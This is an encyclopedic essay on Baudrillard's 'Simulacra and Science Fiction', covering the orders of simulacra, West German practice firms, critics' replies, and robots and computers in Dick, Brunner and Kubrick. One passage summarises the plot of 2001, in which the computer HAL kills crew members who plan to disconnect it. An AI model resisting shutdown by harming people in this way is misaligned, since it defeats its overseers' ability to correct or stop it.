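# Jean Baudrillard's "Simulacra and Science Fiction" and the end of the imaginary

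## The two essays and the three orders of simulacra

"Simulacra and Science Fiction" is a short essay from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's 1981 book *Simulacres et simulation*. It appeared in English in 1991, together with a companion piece, as *Two Essays*. Baudrillard argued that a certain kind of imagination had ended. Science fiction writers used to invent other worlds by extending features of their own world, such as the speed of its engines or the reach of its empires. He thought they could do this only while reality came first and fiction kept some distance from it. Now, he argued, models come first. By a model he meant a scheme, code or programme that people use to produce and manage real things. Because the world itself already comes from models, he thought, novelists have nothing left to extend. He found this new condition in the stories of Philip K. Dick and above all in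 J.G. Ballard's novel *Crash* (1973), whose characters seek sexual excitement in car accidents. The companion piece is entirely about *Crash*.

Baudrillard (1929–2007) started out as a Germanist, translating Bertolt Brecht and Peter Weiss, and began teaching sociology at Nanterre in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard*. His first books treat consumer goods as a system of signs, in which a sports car confers rank through its place among other goods, much as a word carries meaning through its place among other words. In the early 1970s he broke with Marxism because he thought Marxists shared the bourgeoisie's belief that production is the centre of social life. This break matters to the science fiction essay because the essay relies on a history in which production is one of several stages and has already ended.

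### Publication and translation

Ruddick (1992), in *Ballard/Crash/Baudrillard*, dates the *Crash* essay to 1976 and "Simulacra and Science Fiction" to 1980. Baudrillard reused part of the earlier essay in the later one, and several sentences on what separates *Crash* from other science fiction appear in both almost word for word. The later essay's theory of the whole genre therefore developed at least partly from his reading of one novel.

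The 1980 text probably began as a conference paper. Sebastiani, in *Essere rivoluzione per abbandonare l'utopia*, lists Baudrillard among the guests at a symposium in Palermo called "La fantascienza e la critica" (science fiction and criticism), along with the critics Fredric Jameson and Darko Suvin. The symposium took place in October 1978. Pagetti, in *Twenty-Five Years of Science Fiction Criticism in Italy (1953-1978)*, places it "last October" and cites his own comments on it from January 1979. Sebastiani dates it to 1980, the year the publisher Feltrinelli brought out the proceedings. Neither of them gives the title of Baudrillard's paper, so identifying it with the essay depends on his presence at Palermo and on the match between Ruddick's date and that of the proceedings.

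The two essays took years to appear in English. Jonathan Benison summarised Baudrillard's views on science fiction in the journal *Foundation* in November 1984, and the editors of *Science Fiction Studies* first encountered them there, as Csicsery-Ronay (1991) recalls in *Postmodernism's SF/SF's Postmodernism*, the introduction to the journal's special issue of November 1991. The editors first planned only to translate the two essays and ask for reactions. Arthur B. Evans translated them, the critics N. Katherine Hayles, David Porush, Brooks Landon and Vivian Sobchack wrote replies, and Ballard sent a paragraph. Sheila Faria Glaser's English translation of the whole book followed in 1994.

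### Counterfeit, production, simulation

A simulacrum is an artificial likeness or sign. Baudrillard distinguishes three orders of simulacra, which succeed one another in history. Only the oldest fits the word's usual sense of a poor copy of something genuine. He had set out the three orders in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* in 1976, the year of the *Crash* essay. There, each order has a period and a "law of value", roughly the rule by which things and signs acquire their worth. The science fiction essay replaces the periods and laws with an aim for each order and, where Baudrillard can find one, a kind of fiction.

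| Order | Built on | Period (1976 version) | Law of value (1976 version) | Aim (science fiction essay) | Kind of fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: counterfeit | Image and imitation | Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | Natural | A nature restored, or ideally founded, in God's image | Utopia |
| Second: production | Energy, force, the machine | Industrial era | Market | Worldwide application and endless expansion | Science fiction in the strict sense |
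| Third: simulation | Information, the model, cybernetic play | The present, governed by codes | Structural | Maximum "operationality", hyperreality, total control | An open question |

The chief example of the counterfeit in the 1976 book is stucco. In feudal society signs of rank were few and their use was restricted. The rising bourgeoisie of the Renaissance ended that restriction, and signs multiplied to meet demand, each imitating the fixed and binding signs of the old order. Plasterers in Baroque churches and palaces used a single material to imitate velvet curtains, wooden cornices and human flesh. Baudrillard adds a late, modern example, an old cook in the Ardennes named Camille Renault, who remade chairs, sewing machines and an orchestra in concrete, as well as a boar with a real boar's skull inside it. In each case a viewer can still compare the likeness with the thing. The counterfeit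 takes its value from the nature it refers to, which is why Baudrillard speaks of a natural law.

Industrial production makes it pointless to compare a copy with its original. A factory can make two or two million identical objects, none of which is the original of the others. They are equivalent, and any one can be exchanged for any other, like goods on a market. Baudrillard draws this idea from Walter Benjamin's essay "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction" and takes it further. He claims that industry's real achievement was repeatability, and that the whole age of production was an episode in the history of signs.

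In the third order, an object begins as a model designed for reproduction, and the public receives variations that the model allows. Baudrillard's favourite examples are the genetic code and the opinion poll. A pollster's question fixes the range of possible answers, and politicians treat the resulting percentages as public opinion, even though people may not have held those opinions before they were asked. Value in this order is structural, meaning that an item has value through its difference from the other items in the code, as a word does in a language.

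In Baudrillard's scheme, each order absorbs the one before it, so production continues in the third order, but models direct it. A steel mill at full output is therefore no evidence against the scheme, which answers an obvious objection but also makes the scheme hard to test. Near the end of the science fiction essay, Baudrillard restates the sequence as a play on words. The first order is "operatic", with the fantastic stage machinery of grand opera; the second is "operative"; and the third is "operational", in the manner of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback.

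### Utopia, science fiction and the empty third place

Baudrillard assigns each of the first two orders an "imaginary", the stock of other worlds that a culture can picture at a distance from its own reality. Utopia goes with the counterfeit, and science fiction "in the strict sense" goes with production. He then asks whether any imaginary corresponds to the third order, simulation. His "probable answer" is that the "good old" science fiction imagination is dead and that something else is beginning to emerge, in theory as well as in fiction. He expects both to dissolve as separate genres, so his prediction applies to his own essay as well as to the novels it discusses.

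The reasoning behind the first two pairings is fairly clear. Before industry the world had limits, and utopian writers set an ideal society beside the existing one, like an island off a continent. Industry had no evident limit, and science fiction writers took its existing mechanics, metallurgy and energy and scaled them up towards infinity. Science fiction therefore multiplied the possibilities of the existing world, whereas utopia had opposed it with a different one. The third place stays empty because, on Baudrillard's account, the distance between the real and the imagined shrank with each order and has now disappeared.

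This pairing is loose as literary history. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) suits the first period well enough, but authors kept writing utopias after the steam engine arrived. Ursula K. Le Guin subtitled *The Dispossessed* (1974) *An Ambiguous Utopia*, and Sebastiani reports that at Palermo itself Rafail Nudelman spoke on three types of utopia in Soviet science fiction. Baudrillard half concedes the point when, in a parenthesis in his definition of the second order, he mentions the utopias that belong to it and says that desire is part of them. So the pairing can at most identify the most characteristic form of fiction for each order. Baudrillard also does not explain why an order of simulacra should have a characteristic kind of fiction. He takes that for granted, and the question about the third order depends on it, because the lack of a genre there is a problem only if we expect each order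 to have one.

### What simulation means

In ordinary speech, a simulation depends on the thing it imitates. A flight simulator is good if it behaves like an aircraft. Baudrillard reverses this, making the real depend on the simulation. In "The Precession of Simulacra", another essay from the same book, he defines simulation as "the generation by models of a real without origin or reality", a passage Ruddick quotes to define the term. He calls what these models produce the hyperreal, and hyperreality is the condition in which nobody can tell the hyperreal from the real any longer.

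The science fiction essay states the same idea more briefly. Baudrillard says that real events could always outdo fiction but can never outdo the model, because the real is now only the model's "pretext". Opinion polls illustrate this. If an election or a war turns out stranger than any novel, people will say that reality has beaten fiction. A startling poll result doesn't outdo the poll in this way, because the poll itself produced it, and people check it by holding another poll.

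The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates hyperreality with Disneyland, shopping malls, televised sport and virtual reality games, which offer experiences more intense than everyday life. It also notes that many critics reject the wider theory as a form of technological determinism, in which technology plays the explanatory role that Marx gave to the economy. Its examples fit Baudrillard's other writings, but they make hyperreality sound like a matter of spectacle, whereas the example he develops in the science fiction essay is an office.

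### The firms that made nothing

Baudrillard asks what science fiction author would have imagined the "simulacra-factories" of West Germany. By his account, these factories rehired unemployed people to fill all the positions of a traditional manufacturing business, but produced nothing. The staff gave and took orders, competed, wrote memos and kept accounts within a large network of similar firms. He reports that one of the firms went bankrupt and its staff were laid off for a second time.

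Baudrillard concludes that these firms were real, "or hyperreal", rather than fake. A fake depends on a genuine article that it pretends to be, and exposing the fake improves the genuine article's standing. These firms had real hierarchies and memos, and their staff did ordinary office work. Only the product was missing. He thinks they make the "serious" factories hyperreal too. If a business can run its entire routine without a product, then the routine in an ordinary business does not depend on its product either, and the rest of production has no more purpose behind it than this "business simulacrum". He is fascinated that he can no longer draw the line between the simulated firms and ordinary ones.

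The last step does not follow from the example alone, because two offices can keep their books in the same way while only one of them ships cars to customers. Baudrillard needs a further premise, which he argues for in *Symbolic Exchange and Death*: labour has turned from a productive force into a product, which society manufactures and hands out like any other benefit. He says British unions were ready to see the airliner Concorde converted into a bomber so long as the jobs survived. Unless the reader accepts this premise, the German firms, whose only output is employment, are a curiosity rather than plain examples of how the ordinary economy works.

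These firms were a form of training, known in German as the *Übungsfirma*, or practice firm. BIBB, Germany's federal institute for vocational training, describes the practice firm as a method of commercial education, a kind of experimental teaching with an almost serious character that joins theory to practice on the job. The training was in clerical and commercial work, so "factories" is misleading, and "rehire" suggests a job rather than a course. Unemployed people did take part. Trappe (1995), in *Der Beitrag der Übungsfirmen zur Wiedereingliederung von Arbeitslosen mit kaufmännischen Berufen*, studied what the firms contributed to getting people with commercial occupations back into work. The firms' activity therefore had a purpose outside the firm, in the jobs for which people were training. This purpose, which Baudrillard leaves out, weakens his claim that the paperwork referred to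 nothing.

One detail in the German discussion supports Baudrillard, however. BIBB asks whether a trainee could learn an entire commercial occupation in a practice firm, instead of dividing the training between school and workplace as usual. If so, a model of a business would produce real clerks who had never been in a real business, which is close to what Baudrillard means by generating the real from a model. BIBB also attributes the modest response to practice firms partly to their reputation as a *Scheinfirma*, a sham firm. Baudrillard would have rejected that label too, though for reasons that no training officer could have used to defend the firms.

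The bankruptcy is the best part of the story and the least certain. Baudrillard names neither the firm nor the town, and he puts "real" in quotation marks when he says the firm went into real bankruptcy. The money behind the scheme may have run out, costing the trainees actual training places, or the firm may have failed only in its simulated accounts, with the dismissals as one more exercise.

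## Why Baudrillard thought science fiction could no longer project a future

Baudrillard calls the older writers' method, the scaling-up of their own world, projection. He likens it to the work of a pantograph, a jointed drawing instrument that copies a figure at a larger scale. His reasons for thinking that writers could no longer work in this way come to five steps:

1. The real and the imaginary exist only while some distance separates them.
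2. That distance was greatest in utopia and smaller in science fiction, and it disappears once people produce the real from models.
3. Real events could outdo fiction, but they can never outdo the model, so writers have no outside left towards which to extrapolate.
4. The complete mapping of the Earth and the conquest of space mark a turn from centuries of expansion to implosion, the collapse of the distance between things that people used to keep apart.
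5. Fiction therefore has to change direction. Writers must start from models and give them the look of ordinary life, or else restage the past.

### The closing of the distance

Baudrillard's argument starts with the claim that the imaginary gives reality its "specific gravity". He seems to mean that people recognise their own world as the real one partly because they can picture others. A reader of More's *Utopia*, for example, sees England more clearly afterwards. Baudrillard calls the gap between the real and the imaginary a space for "ideal or critical projection", so social critics need it as much as dreamers do.

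Utopian writers had the most of this space because they described a transcendent world, one beyond their own. Baudrillard says that models are immanent, meaning that they leave no outside to reach. People use them to run "hypothetical scenarios" and set up simulated situations, and nothing separates this from managing real affairs. For example, a ministry that wants to know what a petrol shortage would do might write a scenario, run it and set the national reserve by the result. A novelist might once have started from the same "what if", but the ministry asks it as part of running the petrol supply. This is probably what Baudrillard means by "there is no more fiction".

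The two steps in Baudrillard's scale are different kinds of change. From utopia to science fiction, the imagined world comes to resemble the author's own. From science fiction to the model, the order of dependence changes, because the model now comes before the real thing instead of after it. A reader can accept both changes without agreeing that a single distance between the real and the imaginary has been shrinking throughout, and Baudrillard gives no measure that covers both. The end of projection looks inevitable in his essay largely because he treats them as one trend toward zero.

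### Can the real outdo the model?

Baudrillard's claim that the real can never outdo the model could be an observation about the late twentieth century, or it could be true by definition.

Baudrillard's claim about models is false as an observation. In 1948 American pollsters forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat President Truman, and Truman won. The pollsters then changed their sampling methods, so a better model replaced a worse one and polling survived. A defender of Baudrillard could cite that recovery, but doing so changes the claim from one about a particular model to one about "the model" in general, which no event can defeat because every correction counts as more modelling.

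Elsewhere Baudrillard comes close to making the claim true by definition. In *Simulacra and Simulations*, he writes that the real is no longer real, since it is "no longer enveloped by an imaginary". If "real" means whatever stands opposite an imaginary, then the real must vanish when the imaginary does, and no observation could show otherwise. But then the claim is only about how Baudrillard uses the word, and a novelist can't learn from it what she can no longer write. His argument requires the claim to be both true by definition and informative about the world, and he doesn't show that it can be both.

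Hayles (1991), in *The Borders of Madness*, grants that simulacra are common in video stores and supermarkets, but she thinks "implosion" is the wrong word for them because it suggests a sudden and total collapse. In her view, simulacra dominate some places and barely appear in others. An Iowa farmer who has spent the day inspecting seed corn, feeding hogs and spreading manure will not easily believe that he can't tell simulation from reality. She also argues that simulations have boundaries. Disneyland is surrounded by a fence, dense hedges, acres of parking and heavy traffic, and visitors queue for hours in the sun before they ride through the simulated galaxies of Space Mountain. The virtual reality equipment of 1991 worked only as far as its cables reached, and the display broke down when a wearer turned her head faster than the computer could follow. Hayles admits that someone could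 simulate the queue and the traffic too, but she thinks nobody will, because people build simulations to escape physical limits.

These examples vary in strength. Manufacturers have since removed the cables and most of the lag, so the headset mainly shows how crude the technology was in 1991. The farmer is a weaker example than he seems. Iowa's farmers had planted almost nothing but hybrid corn since the 1940s, and seed companies produce it by repeating a fixed breeding scheme every year, which is close to what Baudrillard means by a model. The farmer's ability to tell his hogs from a film about hogs doesn't settle whether a model came before his corn. Baudrillard had also addressed the example of the fence. In "The Precession of Simulacra" he argued that Disneyland's obvious make-believe helps people keep believing that the Los Angeles outside it is real. The traffic is Hayles's best example.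 Engineers plan motorways with models of traffic flow, and a jam forms when more drivers turn up than the plan allowed for, so the drivers stuck in it know that the real has exceeded the model.

Alan Shapiro, a media theorist and former software developer, accepts the facts in Hayles's reply but denies that they count against Baudrillard. In *Decoding Digital Culture with Science Fiction*, Shapiro (2024) agrees that "everything is simulation" is false by the standards of empirical sociology, since there are still bodies and trees, but defends it as "science fiction theory". He reads Baudrillard as using what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided picture with which a researcher can compare actual cases. Baudrillard's picture is of a future society towards which people have long been heading. Shapiro is glad that Baudrillard didn't make the accurate and respectable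 claim that more and more things were becoming virtual, because he thinks that only people who accept the extreme statement will stop defending what is left of "natural reality" and start looking for a way out of simulation.

This defence has difficulties. Ideal types are useful partly because real cases depart from them, so Hayles's farmer becomes a proper test of the theory again. A picture of the society present trends are leading to is also a projection, which Baudrillard says nobody can make any more. Nor does he offer a way out in the science fiction essay, where he writes mostly in the present tense about a change that has already happened. Shapiro also wavers about Baudrillard's aims. In his chapter on Baudrillard he says that challenging the simulacrum was Baudrillard's main concern, but in his introduction he lists giving that challenge priority as one of the ways he differs from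 Baudrillard. He has better support in *Jean Baudrillard and Consumer Objects*, where he quotes a description of the only effective counter-strategy as "a science fiction of the reversibility of the system against itself". A theorist who followed it would push the system's logic until it began to work against the system.

### The full map and the flat in orbit

Baudrillard connects classic science fiction with the exploration and colonisation of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Its imagined universes expanded as empires and markets grew. By the time he wrote, people had mapped and inventoried nearly the whole planet, and globalisation had made it a single market for goods, signs and models. Freud used the term "reality principle" for the mind's adjustment to a world that limits its wishes. Baudrillard says that something like this principle disappears when the map covers all the territory.

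The map comes from a fable by Jorge Luis Borges, in which imperial cartographers draw a map as large as the empire and later generations leave it to rot. In *Simulacra and Simulations*, Baudrillard reverses the fable, so that the map comes first and the territory rots across it. He then says that even the reversed fable is useless, because the difference between map and territory, which gave the map its poetry and the territory its charm, has disappeared.

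Baudrillard thinks space travel finished closing the frontier. In his view, reality holds together only as a limited universe, and it begins to "hemorrhage" when its limits stretch to infinity. His evidence is a two-room flat with kitchen and bath that went into orbit with the last Moon capsule. The description best fits Skylab, the space station that NASA launched in 1973 on the last of its Saturn V Moon rockets, with sleeping compartments, a galley and a shower. Once ordinary housing is in space, space can no longer serve as its opposite. Csicsery-Ronay (1991), in *The SF of Theory*, shows that the flat also appears in "The Orders of Simulacra", where people take it to the Moon along with the flag to extend "the jurisdiction of the real".

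Baudrillard denies that the complete mapping of the Earth caused the decline of science fiction. He calls the two "closely linked" aspects of one process, in which a system begins to reverse when it reaches its saturation point. The denial is prudent, because the dates count against a causal claim. Explorers reached the South Pole in 1911, and Isaac Asimov began publishing his *Foundation* stories, set in a galactic empire, in 1942. If anything, writers seem to have set their stories farther from Earth as the map filled in. But without a causal link, nobody can infer the state of fiction from the state of the map. Baudrillard needs other evidence for the common process, but he offers only his general rule about saturated systems, which he does not argue for.

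### Fiction in reverse

Writers used to make the unreal out of the real, but Baudrillard expects them now to do the opposite, setting up models and then trying to make them resemble everyday life. He compares the result to an animal park or a botanical garden, precise in every detail but without substance. Writers could also rebuild past worlds "in vitro", as he says Dick does with the Civil War in *The Simulacra*. He doesn't explain how the two approaches are related.

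Fredric Jameson had noticed something like the second course in the cinema. Jameson (1982), in *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?*, discusses Stanley Kubrick's *Barry Lyndon*, a brilliant reconstruction of the eighteenth century that some viewers find oddly pointless, as if any period would have done as well. He blames this on consumer society, in which the past has become a set of glossy images.

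Baudrillard is more cautious about science fiction than about the world. He calls the death of the old imagination only the "probable answer", says science fiction will "perhaps" be able to do no more than resurrect the past, and describes "true SF" in the conditional. But he states without qualification that we "can no longer imagine other universes", that projection is "no longer possible" and that the era of hyperreality "has begun". These claims are inconsistent, because if projection were impossible, a genre that depends on it would certainly be dead.

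Near the end of the essay, Baudrillard also admits that a large part of science fiction still belongs to the second order, the order of production. So writers do still project futures, and "no longer possible" has to mean something weaker, perhaps that readers no longer learn anything from such fiction about the world they live in. Baudrillard doesn't argue for this weaker claim. He states a critic's preference instead, saying that only the third order "should be of any genuine interest to us".

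Dalgleish (1997), in *In Search of Wonder Naive Criticism*, defends the fiction that Baudrillard sets aside. Dalgleish argues that most science fiction writers take a meaningful real world and continuous time for granted, since nobody can set a story in the future without assuming that the present leads there. Even the strange vocabulary on the opening pages of such novels eventually helps readers piece the fictional world together and feel at home in it. Ballard is untypical, Dalgleish says, and Baudrillard's "true SF" isn't science fiction at all. Baudrillard had already conceded that such books are few, but he has no good reason for calling them "true" SF, since he offers an account of a whole genre and then keeps only the books that suit it.

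Luckhurst (1991), in *Border Policing*, found a similar habit among postmodern critics. They announce that the border between science fiction and serious literature has gone, then praise a chosen author for crossing it. Luckhurst mentions Baudrillard only in passing, but the pattern fits him. He first dissolves science fiction as a genre, then sorts its works by whether they belong to the third order.

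David Porush accepts more of Baudrillard's diagnosis than the other critics do. He has no doubt that people are about to move into hyperreality, but he expects their imagination to survive there. His evidence, in *The Architextuality of Transcendence* (1991), is the history of the Jerusalem Temple. The Ark of the Covenant lay at the centre of the Temple, behind twenty or more layers of curtains, doors, walls and courtyards. After the Romans destroyed the building in 70 CE, authority passed from the priests to scholars, who surrounded the holy text with layers of commentary, each commenting on the last. Porush argues that the layout of the Talmud preserves the plan of the Temple, and that Jews found a more robust and portable way to transcendence than the one they had lost. He casts Baudrillard as a dispossessed high priest "weeping in the ruins", and he expects virtual reality to succeed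 the written word as the text succeeded the Temple.

The analogy does weaken Baudrillard's unqualified claim that "the gift of transcendence" has gone. He expects a new kind of fiction to emerge, but doesn't consider that transcendence might return in another form. However, the rabbis could move from building to text because both pointed to a God outside them, and Baudrillard's complaint is that nothing outside remains. Porush also treats hyperreality as a technology that people will enter in the future, whereas Baudrillard thought they were already in it and gave the example of a practice firm full of clerks and memos.

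### Theory as science fiction

Baudrillard predicted that theory would meet the same fate as science fiction, but he barely explained why. Csicsery-Ronay argues that a theorist's work consists of finding the gap between signs and the things they refer to, and imagining how to bridge it. If the things are only readouts of the signs, the theorist has nothing left to do. Baudrillard accepts this consequence for his own work in "The Year 2000 Has Already Happened", which Csicsery-Ronay quotes. He says he can no longer "reflect" on anything and can only push hypotheses past the point of no return, where theory loses "all objective validity" but may gain an affinity with the system around it. Hayles had complained that Baudrillard, unlike Dick or the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, never openly acknowledges that his texts are fictional. This passage comes close to acknowledging it, but it does not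 appear in the science fiction essay.

Csicsery-Ronay proposes that we stop treating SF as only a kind of fiction. He keeps "science fiction" for the older genre that followed the norms of the magazine editors Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, and uses "SF" for a mode of awareness. A person in this mode hesitates over whether an imagined technology could become real, and over what it would mean, morally and socially, if it did. By this definition SF can outlast the novels, because anyone who reads news about genetic engineering may hesitate in both ways. But the definition is hard to reconcile with Baudrillard's theory, which it is meant to extend. Csicsery-Ronay describes the first hesitation as a gap between what people can conceive and what may come about, and the second as a gap between what may come about and its significance. If people still experience such gaps, some of the distance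 that Baudrillard declared closed remains.

The historian of science Donna Haraway made more of that opening. Like Baudrillard, she called the boundary between science fiction and social reality an optical illusion in "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), and thought that scientists were translating the world into a problem of coding. But she took the cyborg, a being that combines organism and machine, as a sign that old categories such as gender and species were breaking down, and that people could contest what replaced them. In Csicsery-Ronay's comparison, Haraway holds that nobody can fix the outcome of a process in advance, however thoroughly others have rationalised it, whereas Baudrillard writes as if the end had already come. Csicsery-Ronay is not sure that her hope is justified. He suspects that it may rest on an act of will, and compares it to whistling in the dark.

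Brooks Landon agrees with Baudrillard. In *Responding to the Killer B's* (1991), he quotes the remark that this kind of science fiction is no longer an elsewhere but an everywhere, and says that it contains everything he believes about "late SF". He hears in it an echo of Ballard's 1971 statement that everything was becoming science fiction. Landon offers no evidence, and he says that Baudrillard and Ballard ultimately achieve a "face", something a reader recognises and cannot deny, rather than an argument. The remark he admires also describes a milder fate than the death Baudrillard announces elsewhere in the essay, since science fiction could spread everywhere without dying.

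Jameson agrees with Baudrillard that people cannot imagine the future, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about science fiction. He holds that the genre's "deepest vocation" is to dramatise this incapacity. Its writers try to imagine the unknown and end up with the all too familiar, which shows readers the limits of their own thinking. Invented futures can also let readers see today's supermarkets and missile silos as the remote past of some later world, and so as things that will pass. The imagined future doesn't have to be accurate, or even hopeful, to have this effect.

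Jameson's example is Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Lathe of Heaven* (1971). Its hero, George Orr, has dreams that change reality, and an ambitious psychiatrist tries to use them to improve the world. Each improvement causes an unexpected and occasionally monstrous change elsewhere. Orr cannot dream a utopia, and Jameson thinks the novel is about that impossibility. Jameson also points to a revival of utopian science fiction in the 1970s, when utopia was supposed to be finished. The revival included Joanna Russ's *The Female Man* and Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*, but Baudrillard mentions neither these books nor Le Guin's.

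Jameson and Baudrillard differ most over whether there is a future at all. Jameson thinks history is moving towards a "real" future, which people cannot picture because their society limits what they can think. Baudrillard thinks nothing lies outside the present system, not even a future. Jameson's thesis is hardly easier to test than Baudrillard's, since a critic who expects every imagined future to look impoverished when examined closely will usually find that it does. But Jameson's thesis can account for the large body of projective science fiction that Baudrillard admits still exists and declines to discuss.

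## Robots, computers and the novels of Philip K. Dick

Much science fiction still belongs to the order of production, and Baudrillard admits that it is difficult to separate from the rest. The clearest test he offers is the type of machine involved. Robots belong to the second order, production, and computers to the third, simulation. The first order, the counterfeit, has the clockwork automaton, which he had described in *Symbolic Exchange and Death*.

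### The automaton, the robot and the computer

In a section of that book called "The Automaton and the Robot", Baudrillard treats the automaton as a counterfeit person. The mechanical figures of pre-revolutionary France played the part of courtiers and could play draughts against a living opponent. Spectators compared them with human beings and wondered what lay behind the appearance of either. If clockwork could reproduce every gesture without a soul, perhaps people had no soul either. Baudrillard mentions an illusionist who performed beside an automaton so lifelike that he made his own movements jerky, so the audience would still see a difference, even if they took the machine for the man. The most famous game-playing automaton, Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk of 1770, had a human player hidden inside.

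A robot works, as its name implies (the word comes from the Czech for forced labour), and it doesn't have to look like a person to do so. Baudrillard calls the automaton a person's "analogon" and the robot a person's "equivalent", meaning that a factory owner can replace a person with a robot. Automata were rare one-offs, while robots multiply like other industrial products. He adds that human beings also began to multiply when industry gave them the status of machines.

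Robots had interested Baudrillard since his first book, *The System of Objects* (1968). *Technical Connotation* (Baudrillard, 1996), the English version of its chapter on automatism, starts from people's wish for things to work by themselves. Carmakers satisfied that wish when they got rid of the starting handle. The car became more complicated, since it now depended on a battery, but drivers saw the change as progress. Science fiction writers take the same wish to its limit, and he thinks they have only ever invented one "super-object", the robot. He also says science fiction has "absolutely no prophetic value", because its writers extrapolate from unconscious wishes and not from the real direction of engineering. He had never thought the genre could predict the future, so when he later announced the end of projection, he can't have meant that it had lost that ability.

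In the 1968 chapter, a robot is always a slave. It must have a metal body and jerky gestures, because a robot that moved like a human would frighten people. Its makers may give it every human power except sex. Baudrillard uses Freud to explain this, arguing that the robot stands for its owner's sexuality, tamed and put to work. Because the idea of slavery always implies revolt, he finds revolt implicit in every robot story. When a revolt breaks out, either people restore order or the robot destroys itself, and readers take a strange satisfaction in watching the robot fall apart.

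Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", fits only half of this account. Its robots revolt and kill every human but one. But they look so human that a visitor to the factory mistakes a robot secretary for a young woman, and at the end two of them fall in love. In 1976 Baudrillard left out the sexual explanation and kept the revolt. He wrote that the legend of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted servant gets out of hand, applies to robots and never applied to automata.

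The 1968 chapter also gives a reason, missing from the later essay, for expecting each order to have its own imaginary. Baudrillard argues that people project themselves into the objects they use, so how they imagine follows how their machines work. An old sideboard, a car and a tape recorder can belong to three different kinds of imagination even in the same household. He could hardly describe the newest kind yet, but he expected it to be "cybernetic", with a central myth of the "absolute interrelatedness of the world". By the time of the science fiction essay, he was no longer sure that this new kind of imagination would emerge.

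In that essay the computer follows the robot. Baudrillard says only that computers derive "axiomatically" from the third order, probably because a computer runs on a programme that exists before anything it produces. His play on "operatic", "operative" and "operational" gives a fuller explanation, since he links the operative with producing and using power, and the operational with uncertainty and flux. He doesn't assign the three machines to the three words, but they match. The automaton performs, the robot produces, and a computer that models petrol demand adjusts the plan as the figures come in, without imitating a person or producing petrol.

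### Machines that revolt

Baudrillard warns that one order can easily "contaminate" another. A writer may put a computer into a story and still treat it as a "super-robot", a stronger version of the industrial machine. His examples are the computer in *2001* and Shalmaneser in John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968). He attributes ambivalence and revolt to both, and takes these as reflexes of a "finalized" universe, where things exist for a purpose.

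Baudrillard doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it seems to be that a servant who revolts rejects the master's purpose in favour of another, even if it is only survival. Revolt therefore needs purposes that exist apart from the servant's routine, and pure simulation has none. If a planning model produces an absurd forecast, the analysts correct the data or file the result as another scenario; they don't treat it as disobedience. On this view, a writer whose computer turns on its makers has returned to the older idea of the robot as a factory slave.

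Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* indirectly supports Baudrillard's view. The computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. When it reports a fault that the two waking astronauts cannot find, they plan to disconnect it. HAL kills one of them and three sleeping colleagues, then tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. HAL is an odd sort of rebel because it kills for the purpose its makers gave it, but that purpose places it firmly in a universe of ends. The survivor then removes its memory modules one at a time while it sings more and more slowly. This is the robot's disintegration that Baudrillard described in 1968, although the scene is sadder than his account suggests.

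Shalmaneser is a worse example because it hardly revolts. It belongs to a corporation that plans to develop Beninia, a poor, unusually peaceful African country. It never turns on anyone, but it refuses to accept the data about Beninia because they don't match what it knows about human behaviour. The sociologist Chad Mulligan gets it working again by having it assume an unknown factor, and researchers later find one, an inherited trait that suppresses aggression. Shalmaneser checks a real country against a model and rejects the country, which sounds much more like the third order than the second. The plot also goes against Baudrillard's claim that the real can never outdo the model, since Beninia does so and people learn something by finding out why.

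Elsewhere, Baudrillard lists "certain passages" of *Stand on Zanzibar* among the fiction that does belong to simulation, along with Norman Spinrad's *Bug Jack Barron* (1969). He doesn't identify the passages, but one is likely to be about the television service that shows viewers a couple called Mr and Mrs Everywhere, altered to look like them. Placing one novel in both orders is consistent with his warning about contamination, but it makes his test weak, because a reader can't tell which order a book belongs to from its machines if both orders can appear in the same book, and even in the same computer.

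### Dick and the missing double

Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) is Baudrillard's first example of a writer already working in the third order, although he finds *Crash* more convincing. He says that Dick's reader is in a total simulation "from the outset", without origin, past or future. This, he insists, has nothing to do with Dick's use of the word "simulacra". Science fiction had always featured artificial beings and other worlds, but as doubles, such as an android beside the person it copies or a parallel Earth beside ours. A double implies an original, so the reader can compare the two, and the hero may be able to cross from one to the other, as Alice goes through the looking-glass. In Dick's stories, according to Baudrillard, the double has disappeared. The reader is already in the other world, which is no longer "other" because there is no first world to compare it with.

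Dick's *Ubik* (1969) shows what this might mean. An explosion seems to kill Glen Runciter and spare Joe Chip and his other employees. Then the employees' appliances turn into older models, and the world slips back to 1939. They learn that they died and Runciter survived, and that they share a dream in cold storage while he tries to reach them. At the very end, Runciter finds Joe Chip's face on his own coins, so the reader cannot be sure that his world is outside the dream.

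Baudrillard doesn't mention *Ubik*, but Rosa (2008), in *A Misreading Gone Too Far?*, thinks it and *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* (1965) would have served him better than the novels he chose. Rosa checked all four references to Dick in *Simulacres et simulation* and found mistakes in three. In a chapter on advertising, Baudrillard describes the "papoola" from *The Simulacra* (1964) as an electronic parasite that clings to the body and repeats advertisements. In the novel it is a Martian creature, or an imitation of one, and Rosa thinks Baudrillard confused it with the novel's intrusive Nitz commercials. In the science fiction essay, Baudrillard credits *The Simulacra* with a reconstruction of the American Civil War that comes from *We Can Build You* (1972). He also twice puts Dick's middle initial first, once as "K. Philip Dick".

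Both novels were available in French, so Rosa suspects a hasty reading, perhaps on someone else's recommendation. Baudrillard had not mentioned Dick in *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Rosa wonders whether he learned of him from Boris Eizykman's book *Science-fiction et capitalisme* (1973) or from an interview that French television filmed with Dick at Disneyland.

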